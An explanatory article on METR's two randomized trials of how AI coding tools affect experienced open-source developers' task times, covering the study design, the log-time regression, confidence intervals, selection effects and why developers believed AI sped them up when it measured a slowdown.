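# METR's February 2026 study of AI coding tools and developer productivity

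## What METR published in February 2026

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, runs experiments to find out whether AI tools make experienced programmers faster. On 24 February 2026 it reported on the second of these experiments in a post titled *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR (2026) estimated that developers returning from the first experiment finished tasks in 18% less time when they could use AI, and that newly recruited developers finished in 4% less. Both margins of error included no effect. METR put little trust in these figures and thought its central estimate was probably "a bad proxy for the real productivity impact" of AI tools on the people it had studied.

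The trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers, required them to do about half of their tasks without AI. A growing share of programmers declined to join because they did not want to work that way, and others joined but held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR suspects that AI helps most with these missing people and tasks, so the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. From talking to participants, it believes that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, when developers in its first trial took 19% longer with AI than without. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of this change.

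The result was not always reported accurately. By early April people were citing it online as an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, rejected that reading because METR's data were too compromised to give a reliable answer. METR's own quarterly summary, *Progress Report* (2026), is also worded a little more strongly than the post. In it, METR writes that the new data suggest recent models "cause material acceleration", though it adds straight away that the method has become unreliable. "Material" implies a sizeable effect, but METR had just said that its data could hardly show the effect's size.

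On 17 February, a week before the post, METR published *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). In it, METR researcher Amy Deng used the records of 5,305 sessions with the programming tool Claude Code to estimate how much time seven METR staff had saved. She was looking for a cheaper alternative to trials in which people must work without AI, and treated the result as a soft upper limit on the benefit. The study appeared in *Notes*, METR's series for rough updates and speculation.

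### Why METR times programmers

METR (pronounced "meter") stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, and it took its present name in 2023, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. METR studies the most advanced AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. It says it wants to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Donations provide nearly all of its income. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments.

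The time people take to fix bugs bears on these worries because the people who build AI models do much of their work by writing code. If AI tools let them write it faster, they may produce the next models sooner, and those models may be better programmers and speed up the work again. In its recruitment notice for the first trial, METR told prospective participants that it wanted to know when models might greatly speed up AI research and development and so create "a feedback loop that would greatly accelerate AI progress". METR also counted it in an applicant's favour if their project had some relevance to AI research. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reprints the notice.

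METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automating AI research compresses what would be many years of progress at the current rate into months. METR worries that people might then have too little time to respond to a danger even after it became obvious, so it wants to detect any acceleration early. Its *Progress Report* (2025) calls tracking acceleration "a top priority" and describes the first trial's method as promising for early warning.

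Faster coding does not necessarily speed up research by the same amount, because researchers also choose questions, wait for experiments to run and argue about what the results mean. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026), who works at METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, for the same reason. Open-source developers provide even less direct evidence, since they stand in for engineers whom METR cannot so easily put into a trial. A speedup among them would be only a warning sign about AI research.

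Researchers usually follow the progress of AI by scoring models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. This is simpler than paying people to do timed work, but METR lists several complaints about benchmarks in its recruitment notice. They tend to consist of small, artificial exercises. Researchers often have to build extra software before a model can attempt the problems, and the model can then fail because of trivial faults in that software. Benchmarks also stop being useful quickly, because models soon go from making some progress on a task to doing it almost perfectly. Measuring the speed of people working with AI is useful across a wider range of models, because even a weak model may help a programmer a little, and in 2025 even a powerful one was some way from replacing the programmer.

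METR ran an AI agent on a small set of the tasks from the first trial. The agent's code often passed all the automatic test cases but very rarely passed a manual review. This shows that a benchmark score can greatly overstate how useful an agent's code is.

### What a task is, and what chance can and cannot fix

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, copy and propose changes to. A project's code and other files are kept in a *repository*. Becker and colleagues illustrate how changes are made with an example from pandas, a popular package for the programming language Python. Somebody noticed that its function for calculating correlations was returning values well above 1, although correlations by definition lie between −1 and 1. Their report is an *issue*, an entry in the project's list of bugs to fix and features to build. Another contributor wrote a correction that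 forces the result back into the permitted range, and submitted it as a *pull request*, a proposal to change the repository. A reviewer read the proposal and asked whether other functions needed a similar fix. Once the contributor has dealt with such comments, the project merges the new code and closes the issue. In METR's trials, developers work on real tasks of this kind, which they choose from their own projects.

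Developers use AI on the issues where they expect it to help, so comparing the issues they solved with AI to those they solved without it would be misleading. In a *randomized trial*, the developer first describes a task, which is then randomly assigned to be AI-allowed or AI-disallowed. Developers may still choose not to use AI on an AI-allowed task. Over many tasks, the two groups should be about equally difficult, so a difference in average time can be attributed to access to AI.

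*Uplift* is the change in a person's productivity caused by access to AI. METR's two trials measure it in time, as how much longer or shorter a task takes with AI. One can also measure uplift in value, as how much more a person's work is worth with AI, and the two measures can differ widely. If someone uses AI to build a small tool in ten minutes that would have taken a day by hand, they have saved most of a day when measured in time. But if they would never have spent a day on it, the gain is whatever the tool is worth.

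One side can still get a few unusually hard tasks by chance, so researchers give an estimate with a *confidence interval*, the range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. METR uses 95% intervals, which means that if it repeated a trial many times and calculated an interval the same way each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. For the 18% reduction in time among developers from the first trial, the interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more. The data are therefore compatible with AI having helped these developers a great deal or having slowed them down slightly.

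This kind of interval accounts only for chance, not for a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. Tasks are randomly assigned only after developers have decided whether to sign up and which tasks to submit. If the developers who gain most from AI don't sign up, the comparison is still fair for those who do, but the resulting figure is too low for developers in general. Recruiting more people of the same kind would narrow the interval but would not reduce this error. METR's verdict on its second trial is based much more on this problem than on the width of its intervals.

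### From autocomplete to coding agents

The selection effect grew because the tools changed. For decades, code editors have had autocomplete, which lets a programmer who has defined a function called `add_two_numbers` type the first few letters and have the editor fill in the rest. Editors with AI can also suggest the line of code that does the adding, based on the function's name and its two inputs. Around the same time, programmers also began asking chatbots questions in a web browser and copying the answers into their code.

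Participants in the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet models. Cursor offered autocomplete and a chat window beside the code. It also already had an "agent mode", in which the model could search the project, run commands and edit files, and the programmer then reviewed the proposed changes and accepted or rejected them. Only 44% of participants had used Cursor before, although 93% had used tools such as ChatGPT.

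During 2025, open-source developers took up Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both are *coding agents*, AI systems that plan, edit files and run commands over many steps with little human input. A developer can hand the correlation bug to such an agent, which looks for the faulty function, writes a correction, runs the project's tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Some participants in the second trial worked on an unrelated task while they waited, and then found it hard to say how long the first had taken. Others ran several agents at once. Task times are easier to measure when a developer does one thing at a time, and fewer developers worked that way with coding agents.

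The models inside these tools also improved. METR roughly gauges this with what it calls a *time horizon*. It measures how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and then calculates the length of task at which a given model should succeed half the time. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and the model may finish them much faster than people do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, could manage tasks of about 40 minutes. METR estimated 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, Lee gives METR's estimate as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left METR without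 a firm upper limit.

These horizons are not forecasts of what a trial should find. The tasks behind them are self-contained, and the people who set the human times had little background in the tasks, like a new employee or a freelancer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns explicitly that an 8-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work. The developers in the first trial had worked on their repositories for five years on average and knew a great deal about their code that nobody had written down. To save them any time, a model has to outperform them on code they know well.

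METR describes its February estimates as evidence about the AI of late 2025. They were slightly out of date when they appeared, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models on 5 February (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). By December 2026 they were much more out of date. METR had been warning since May that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and participants in a more recent METR pilot study were using models as new as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

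## How the two trials measured time with and without AI

### One task, from description to final hours

stdlib, a large library of JavaScript code, includes a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it returned a separate sentence for every exclamation mark. A developer in METR's first trial put this bug on a list of tasks and forecast that fixing it would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. A simulated coin flip then made the task AI-disallowed. The developer fixed the bug in 24 minutes and had nothing to change after review, so the task went into the data as 24 minutes of work without AI.

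Becker and colleagues used this procedure for all but 25 of the trial's 246 tasks. They randomized the other 25, which came early in the trial, in a more complicated way, and leaving these out barely changes the result. Before the coin flip, developers wrote a short description of each task, labelled its type, such as bug fix or new feature, and gave the two forecasts. METR asked each developer to provide at least ten tasks and to split any that would take more than about two hours. Around half of the tasks were not on the projects' own issue lists, but all were work the developers wanted to contribute, and the results went through the projects' usual review.

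On AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any AI tools they liked. On AI-disallowed tasks, they could not use generative AI, including chatbots and autocomplete based on a language model. They could still use search engines, although some of these use AI behind the scenes. Developers could do their tasks in any order, which leaves a small chance of bias. For example, someone might save the AI-disallowed tasks for when they had the most energy. No developer reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues could not rule it out.

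For each task, developers reported how long they worked before submitting the pull request and how long they spent afterwards on changes the reviewer wanted. METR added the two together. The total counts only the developer's active work, so it may be much shorter than the time the project waits for the fix. If a developer spends two and a half hours on a fix over a week, waits three days for a review and then makes changes for 20 minutes, the total is 2 hours and 50 minutes.

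For 27 tasks, nobody had reviewed the work by the end of the trial. METR filled in the missing review times with the average for the same condition, 15 minutes for AI-allowed tasks and 9 for AI-disallowed ones. To test how much this choice affected the result, it assumed an hour for one condition and zero for the other, then the reverse. Developers were still slower with AI, by 14% in one case and 23% in the other. *Effect of AI on programming productivity* (Reinhart, 2025), a statistics exercise based on the released data, reports instead that METR began collecting review times only halfway through the study, which is hard to reconcile with just 27 missing values. Reviews took up a small part of the total time, though, so the discrepancy probably matters little.

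People can misjudge how long they have worked, so METR also asked developers to record their screens. For tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on reported times and 25% based on the length of the recordings. Errors in reporting therefore cannot explain much of the first trial's result.

In the recordings that METR had people examine in detail, developers used AI in 3 of 54 AI-disallowed tasks, at least once apparently by accident, and did not use it in about 16% of the 44 AI-allowed tasks. METR excluded one developer for widespread cheating. Otherwise, it compared tasks by the condition the coin flip had assigned, even when the developer had not followed it. The comparison therefore measures the effect of having access to AI. The effect of using AI is probably a little larger, because developers used it in some disallowed tasks and did not use it in some allowed ones.

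METR paid developers by the hour. It had considered a bonus for each finished task, which would have given them a reason to hurry but might also have tempted them to split tasks into smaller ones or lower their standards.

### Why the task list comes before the coin flip

A simpler study could involve giving some programmers AI for a month, withholding it from others and counting what each group produces. Several earlier studies did something like this, measuring output in lines of code or pull requests. But AI can raise both counts without anybody getting more done. It may write 200 lines for a function that a person would have written in 120, and a developer may submit three small pull requests instead of one large one.

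The first trial's data show how badly a line count could mislead about productivity. Developers took 19% longer over their tasks when AI was allowed, yet they wrote 47% more code for each hour that they had forecast the work would take without AI. The 47% is uncertain, since a difference at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in six even if AI had no effect on the amount of code.

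Listing the tasks first means that each one counts once, however many lines or pull requests it takes. It also prevents developers from choosing tasks to suit the condition. If they could choose a task after learning whether they could use AI, they might pick a long, repetitive job when AI was allowed and a quick fix when it wasn't. The times would then differ because the tasks were different. Developers still decide which tasks go on the list, and this became a serious problem in the second trial.

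A task description also leaves developers some freedom in how much work to do. One developer in the first trial said that some tedious changes seemed worth making only with AI. In the second trial, some developers told METR that how much documentation or how many tests they wrote depended on whether AI was allowed. METR's comparison includes the time spent on this extra work but not its value to the project.

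### The regression

METR wants to estimate the average time for AI-allowed tasks divided by the average time for AI-disallowed tasks, minus one. The obvious method, dividing one observed average by the other, gives 34% more time with AI in the first trial, well above the published 19%.

Most of the difference comes from chance. Developers had forecast that, without AI, the tasks that ended up AI-allowed would take 116 minutes on average and the others 106. A gap of this size easily arises by chance, but it means the AI-allowed tasks were probably a bit harder. Dividing the raw ratio of 1.34 by the ratio of the forecasts, 1.09, gives about 1.22.

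Becker and colleagues make this kind of adjustment with a regression, which they set out in Appendix D of their paper:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. AI is 1 if the task was AI-allowed and 0 if it was AI-disallowed. The logarithms are natural. METR knows T, F and the condition for every task, and it uses ordinary least squares to choose the values of α, β and δ that minimize the sum of the squared leftover errors, the ε terms.

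Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so adding β to the logarithm of a time multiplies the time by a fixed factor. Under this equation, AI changes the time for every task by the same percentage. If AI cuts times by 10%, it saves two minutes on a 20-minute task and 12 minutes on a two-hour one. A constant percentage is more plausible than a fixed saving in minutes, and using logarithms keeps a few very long tasks from dominating the result.

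The trial was designed to estimate β, the difference in log time between an AI-allowed task and an AI-disallowed task with the same forecast. δ describes how actual times rise with forecasts. If δ is 1, a task with twice the forecast takes twice as long on average, and if δ is 0.8, it takes about 1.74 times as long. The constant α sets the overall level of actual times, and is higher if developers usually take longer than they forecast.

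ε includes everything else that affects how long a task takes, such as a bug turning out to be easy or an interruption that the developer forgets to subtract. Suppose α is 0 and δ is 1. The equation then predicts 60 minutes for the stdlib bug, the same as the forecast. It took 24, so its ε is the logarithm of 24/60, or about −0.92.

### Why a poor forecast does no harm

Tasks in the trial ranged from minutes to hours of work. Without the forecasts, all of that variation would end up in ε, making the effect of AI harder to detect. The forecasts account for part of the variation. Their correlation with actual times was 0.59 for AI-disallowed tasks and 0.64 for AI-allowed tasks, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This leaves less variation unexplained, so METR can estimate β more precisely from the same number of tasks.

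METR collected developers' forecasts before the coin flip, so the outcome could not influence them. The regression can therefore use the forecasts even though developers were wrong about how much AI would help. A developer who always guesses too low does so for both kinds of task, which mostly shifts α and leaves β alone. The procedure would fail if developers made their forecasts after learning the condition. Someone annoyed at having to work by hand might then forecast a longer time, which would make the task look harder than it was, and the regression would wrongly adjust for the difference.

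METR used only the forecast without AI in its main regression. It got similar results when it used the forecast with AI instead, and when it gave each developer a separate baseline.

### From β to a percentage, and to an interval

To convert β into a change in completion time, METR calculates exp(β) − 1, where exp(β) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power β. For developers from the first trial who returned for the second, the published estimate of −18% corresponds to a β of about −0.198. Since exp(−0.198) is 0.82, a task that would take 60 minutes without AI takes about 49 minutes with it.

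The conversion gives the correct ratio of average times if the unexplained scatter, ε, is the same in both conditions. Suppose that AI helps a little on most tasks but occasionally leads a developer to spend hours on an approach that fails. The AI-allowed times would then be more scattered, and their average would be higher than exp(β) implies, because the logarithm reduces the influence of very long tasks. Becker and colleagues state this condition and found no reason to doubt it when they checked the first trial's data.

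METR calculates the confidence interval from the standard error of β, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the trial were repeated. It takes β plus or minus 1.96 standard errors and converts both ends to percentages. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a later reanalysis, puts β for the first trial at 0.174, with a standard deviation of 0.080, which is used here as the standard error. The interval therefore runs from 0.017 to 0.331. Converted to percentages, this is 2% to 39% more time, around an estimate of 19%, which matches the figures METR published. The upper end is further from the estimate than the lower end because the interval is symmetrical only in logarithms.

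METR uses HC3 standard errors, which remain valid if some kinds of task are more unpredictable than others. One developer's tasks may resemble each other, so 246 tasks from 16 people could contain less information than 246 tasks from 246 people. Becker and colleagues nonetheless treat each task as an independent observation, because they randomized by task and did not pick their developers at random from a larger population. Grouping the errors by developer gave similar intervals. Repeatedly redrawing developers, and then their tasks, at random from the data gave somewhat wider ones.

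### Less time and more speed

A developer who takes 18% less time per task works 22% faster. Work that would take 40 hours without AI takes 32.8 hours, and in the full 40 hours the developer could do 1.22 times as much (1/0.82). Working 18% faster would reduce the time per task by only 15%, to 1/1.18 of the original.

The percentage changes in time and speed are close for small effects but differ more for large ones. Halving the time doubles the speed, and 90% less time means working ten times as fast. The 19% increase in time in the first trial means working at 84% of the normal speed, or 16% slower.

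Becker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that calling a change in time a speedup or slowdown is "a mild abuse of language". METR's post about the second trial is more confusing because it reports that tasks took 18% less time as "a speedup of -18%", which literally means a slowdown. Some people online cited this result as an 18% productivity boost, but the data weren't good enough to support any such figure, and an 18% reduction in time would be a 22% increase in productivity.

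### What METR kept and what it changed

The second trial followed the same basic plan, but METR's post does not describe the regression behind the new estimates. TFD (2026), an outside analyst, worked with the released data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The data include forecasts and the implementation time for each task. As far as TFD could tell, METR had again regressed log time on the condition and the log of the forecast without AI. TFD ran that regression on all developers together and found a 6% speedup. (TFD initially made an error in the conversion from β and later corrected it.) METR published no combined figure, but 6% lies between its estimates for new and returning developers, as expected of a combined estimate.

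The published intervals are also consistent with a calculation in logarithms. For returning developers, the interval runs from −38% to +9%. In logarithms, its ends are −0.478 and 0.086, and their midpoint, −0.196, converts back to METR's estimate of −18%. The ordinary midpoint would be −14.5%. The estimate for new developers also matches the logarithmic midpoint of its interval. This supports TFD's reading, but other methods that use logarithms would produce the same match, so it doesn't settle whether METR adjusted for the forecasts.

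It is less clear whether METR kept its other safeguards, because the post mentions neither screen recordings nor a separate figure for time spent after review. Recordings would have been more useful in the second trial than in the first, because coding agents had made it harder for some developers to report their times. If METR had no recordings to check these reports against, it cannot show that they were about right, which it could do for the first trial.

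| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | February to June 2025 | Began August 2025, reported February 2026 |
| Developers | 16 | 57 (10 returning, 47 new) |
| Tasks | 246 (136 AI-allowed, 110 AI-disallowed) | More than 800 |
| Projects | 14 repositories, mostly large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code | 143 repositories, including smaller, newer and less mature ones |
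| Experience | Typically over ten years as a software engineer; five years on the repository on average | Median of ten years |
| Pay | $150 an hour | $50 an hour |
| AI tools | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Newer tools, increasingly coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex |
| Source of times | Developers' reports of active time before and after review | Developers' reports of time per task |
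| Screen recordings | Yes, for most tasks | Not mentioned |
| Estimate | Regression on log time, adjusted for the forecast without AI | Apparently the same |

For the first trial, METR looked for people who already knew a substantial project well. Applicants needed at least a year of professional experience and six months as an active maintainer of their repository. The repository generally had to have at least 500 stars, which users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to projects that interest them. Fifty-one people filled in the initial survey, and METR narrowed them down to about 20, of whom 16 contributed data. Each had a half-hour call in which METR made sure they could use Cursor to edit a file in their own project, accept the change and undo it.

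The second trial has more than three times as many tasks, but so much else changed that its results are hard to compare directly with the first trial's. A new developer on a small, young project may benefit more from AI than a veteran of a million-line one, even with identical tools. Pay also fell by two thirds, which may have affected who took part. METR therefore reports returning developers separately. They had used AI in both trials, and a change in their results is less likely to come from a change in who METR recruited. But only ten developers returned, and they may differ from those who were unwilling to come back.

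## The first trial: slower with AI, but convinced of being faster

METR published the results of its first trial in July 2025. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although their forecasts before the coin flips implied that it would cut their time by 24%. At the end, they still thought it had cut their time by 20%.

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to predict the result. These experts knew how the trial worked, which projects were taking part and how much experience the developers had with AI tools. METR offered them up to $50 each for an accurate prediction, and offered about a third of them up to $100. On average, they predicted even larger time savings than the developers had.

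| | Change in completion time | Time with AI for a task that takes 60 minutes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning specialists' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 71 minutes (61 to 83) |

The confidence interval barely excludes zero, so the evidence that AI slowed these developers down at all is fairly weak. The evidence that they misjudged its effect is much stronger, because even the interval's lower end, 2% more time, is far from the 20% less that they estimated. In an August 2025 post about its presentation of the trial, METR said it had considered leading with the misjudgement for this reason. It also expected the misjudgement to hold in more settings than the slowdown.

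The developers' forecast of 24% combines their predictions for individual tasks, while the later figure of 20% averages one overall estimate from each developer, giving more weight to those who completed more tasks. The small drop is therefore poor evidence that they learned anything from the experience.

AI did not slow the developers down on tasks where they had forecast that it would save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. They seem to have known which tasks suited AI better, but to have been too optimistic about all of them. METR estimates that AI slowed down 12 of the 16 developers and sped up the other four, although these individual estimates are rough because each developer did about 15 tasks.

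### Where the time went

To find out how developers spent the extra time, METR had people watch 128 of the screen recordings, 143 hours in all, and label the developer's activity about every ten seconds. It then removed recordings that showed cheating, had long gaps, or differed in length by more than 20% from the time the developer reported. This left 74 recordings, covering 84 hours of work.

When AI was allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and less reading or searching for information. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for the model and reviewed what it produced. They were also idle somewhat more often, with nothing happening on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up the model's output took about 9% of their time, and waiting for it took about 4%. One developer said he spent the waits on Twitter, and another said he never waited more than about 20 seconds.

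Waiting for the AI cannot account for much of the slowdown. If developers spent 4% of their time waiting across all AI-allowed tasks, a model that answered instantly would cut the 71 minutes in the table to a little under 69, still 14% longer than working without AI. Reviewing the AI's output took more than twice as long as waiting, and developers would still need to do it with faster models.

### Five likely causes

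Becker and colleagues looked at 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown. They judged that five probably contributed and six probably did not, and they could not tell for the other ten. Many of these judgements are based on interviews or on comparisons between small groups of tasks, and METR describes the whole analysis as speculative.

Some of the most direct evidence is for the models' unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated, according to usage data for the 13 who used subscriptions from METR. They often spent time reading, testing or editing a change before rejecting it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid everything and solved it by hand. Every developer also reported having to modify the code they accepted, 56% said they often had to make major changes, and 75% said they read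 every line.

The developers also knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. In the second half of the trial, METR asked them to rate their experience with each type of task and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and on those they could do from memory. It could help with unfamiliar tasks. One developer using Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change to a project, estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

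Much of what the developers knew was not written down where a model could read it. One explained that a line of code had to stay because of an odd case of compatibility with older versions, which the model could not have known. Another compared AI to a new contributor who makes edits in the wrong place. In an interview titled *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, the software engineer Patrick McKenzie suggested to Becker, one of the trial's leaders, that better tools might soon learn a project's house style. Becker thought this plausible but wanted to see it tested, because "style" here includes whether different parts of the program work together properly.

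The fourth factor is the size and complexity of the projects, which were about ten years old on average. Developers complained that the model changed unrelated parts of large files, or introduced as many errors as it fixed during a big reorganization of the code. METR's evidence for this factor is comments like these and a comparison with other studies, in which AI sped up people writing small new programs. Those studies also differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the record of rejected suggestions.

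The last factor is over-optimism. If developers had noticed that AI was slowing them down, they could have stopped using it and lost little. Instead, they thought it was saving them time and kept using it. This helps explain why the slowdown persisted, but something else must have caused it.

### Other explanations METR tested

A surprising result from 16 people could easily come from a flaw in the trial. Becker told McKenzie that when the data started coming in, his team thought the slowdown couldn't be true and watched many hours of recordings to look for a mistake. Other methods of estimating the effect from the same data also showed a slowdown, and developers used AI on tasks where it was disallowed too rarely to affect the result much.

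Unfinished tasks were a more serious worry, because if developers had abandoned the hardest AI-disallowed tasks, the remaining ones would have been easier and AI would have looked slower than it was. Three developers left a total of seven AI-disallowed tasks unfinished, and four left a total of six AI-allowed ones. Among developers who finished everything, the slowdown was 21%. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, 11 because they proved too hard. METR reviewed these tasks, asked the developers about them, and found no sign that they had dropped any because of whether AI was allowed.

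Among developers who used comparable editors with and without AI, the slowdown was still 24%. Many developers used Cursor or VS Code in both conditions; VS Code is the most popular code editor, and Cursor is a modified version of it. Others normally worked in a different editor and switched to Cursor only for AI-allowed tasks, so the unfamiliar program might have cost them time. Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, and the models the developers used most were among the best available at the time.

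METR had more trouble ruling out that the trial itself encouraged developers to use AI too much. Several said that taking part had sometimes led them to use it unproductively. Those who said they were experimenting with AI, or using it as much as possible, were slowed somewhat more than those who said they used it as normal, but METR did not consider the difference clear. Developers may also have done more work on each task when they had AI, but those who reported this were slowed less than the rest, which counts against it as the explanation.

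### Had the developers practised enough?

The most common objection was that the developers were still learning their tools, since 56% of them had never used Cursor before. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argued on his blog that AI tools have a much steeper learning curve than people expect, and that the trial had mainly measured developers who were just starting to learn them.

METR's data do not show much of a learning curve. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as those who had not. Excluding each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks left the slowdown about the same, which suggests that beginners' mistakes were not the cause. METR also grouped tasks by the developer's hours of Cursor experience at the time and found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours.

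Above 50 hours, however, tasks took about 25% less time with AI. All of these tasks came from a single developer, and supporters of the practice argument often cited that person. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reported that the developer saw "a lot of speedup", but said that one developer is not very representative.

Then a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down. Adding their tasks to the group with over 50 hours of experience changes that group's estimate from about 25% less time with AI to roughly no difference. METR explained this in a footnote but left its chart unchanged, because it did not want to treat one developer's experience differently from the others'. The chart alone therefore still appears to support the argument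 that developers get faster with practice.

In a reply that Willison published, Nate Rush, who led the trial with Becker, argued that a learning curve alone could not explain why METR's result was different, because some earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more practice. He added that more than 90% of the developers had experience prompting language models, which most outside reviewers had considered the important skill before they knew the result. Rush also pointed out that heavy use of AI could make people worse at programming without it, in which case AI would appear to save more time even if they had become no faster with it.

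Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to develop, a possibility the trial could not test. The corrected data remove the best evidence that experienced Cursor users were faster, but they include only two such developers, too few to show that long practice makes no difference. Willison agreed with Rush's warning against settling on a single cause, though he still leaned towards the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects as the explanation.

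Quentin Anthony, another participant, took 38% less time with AI, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). He did not blame other people's slowdowns on a lack of skill. He thought developers call language models tools but treat them "more like a magic bullet".

### A participant's nine tasks with AI

Domenic Denicola, who also took part, has maintained jsdom since 2012. The project reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript and has just over a million lines of code. He worked on 19 tasks over several weekends in March and April 2025 and was allowed to use AI on nine of them. He had little experience with tools like Cursor's agent mode, partly because his employer, Google, did not let him use most outside AI tools at work. But he doubted that inexperience explained much of the slowdown, because he had not found agent mode hard to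 learn.

His main complaint was that the agents did not fit their work to the project. When he asked for large numbers of tests, the code had too many comments and did not follow conventions that were obvious from neighbouring files. After he refined his instructions, an agent would produce three or four good tests in a row and then go badly wrong, so he had to start a new session. On another task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro added a constant that is not in the relevant web standard, although older parts of the standard have similar ones. Its replies kept justifying the addition after he objected.

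Two of his AI-allowed tasks took more than four hours each, although he had forecast half an hour for one and an hour for the other. He didn't treat this as proof that AI had slowed him down, because he had also overestimated some AI-disallowed tasks and underestimated others. He found some of the repetitive work more engaging with AI, since getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game, but he did not think the work went any faster. He wrote this after learning the trial's result, which may have influenced how he remembered the work.

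### Why it felt faster

Developers had their own records of how long each task took, but no record of how long a task done with AI would have taken without it. If a bug takes 71 minutes to fix with AI and would have taken 60 without it, the developer can only guess at the second number. If the work felt easier, they may well guess too high. One developer told METR that working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that this is only because the developers misjudged its speed, and suggest that some may have accepted slower work because it was easier.

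Another possible reason, McKenzie suggested, is that programmers lose track of time when they are absorbed in a problem. The trial was not designed to test any of these ideas. In IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Rush said that METR's work "does not fully speak to" the cause of the gap.

Other people make a similar mistake on much simpler work. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 people on tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking. Participants often chose AI even when it was inefficient, and they overestimated how much time and effort it saved. Using AI once also made them more likely to use it again in the same session. These tasks differ greatly from fixing a bug in a million-line project, but the results make it less likely that METR's 16 developers were unusually bad at judging time.

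People can also underestimate how much AI speeds them up. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares METR's result with that of an earlier trial, which used a small, well-defined task. Programmers in that trial estimated that AI had made them about 35% more productive, which was less than the speedup the researchers measured. In his conversation with McKenzie, Becker was not sure that people are systematically too optimistic, but he thought their reports were unreliable.

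In the wider literature, the errors lean towards optimism. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of AI coding assistants, found that positive results were most common where researchers relied on people's perceptions or reported general tendencies. Objective measurements and statistical tests gave more neutral and negative results. Another review, *Vibe Coding* (2026), found that results spanned about 70 percentage points, with claims from users and vendors at the top and independent measurements at the bottom. Part of that gap comes from differences in the people, tools and tasks studied, rather than from misperception.

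METR considered the developers' misjudgement at least as important as the slowdown. People had proposed tracking the automation of AI research by asking employees of AI companies how much faster AI was making them. If skilled developers who record their times can believe AI sped them up when it slowed them down, such a survey could show a large speedup where there is none, or miss a real one.

### Warnings and headlines

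METR expected people to read too much into the trial, so Becker and colleagues included a table of claims it does not support. They wrote that the trial did not show that AI fails to speed up most developers, or people in other kinds of work. It also did not show that these developers would still be slower with better models, more practice or better ways of using the existing tools. They thought AI might well save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

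METR also had to choose a title for its main chart, which it expected people to share without the paper. It considered "Developers Overestimate Speedup", the finding it trusted more. But it was confident that it had measured a real slowdown among these developers, and thought the milder title would understate that result. It also worried about letting its own expectations shape the message, since many of its researchers believed AI was advancing quickly. It chose a title about the slowdown and added details about the developers and their projects.

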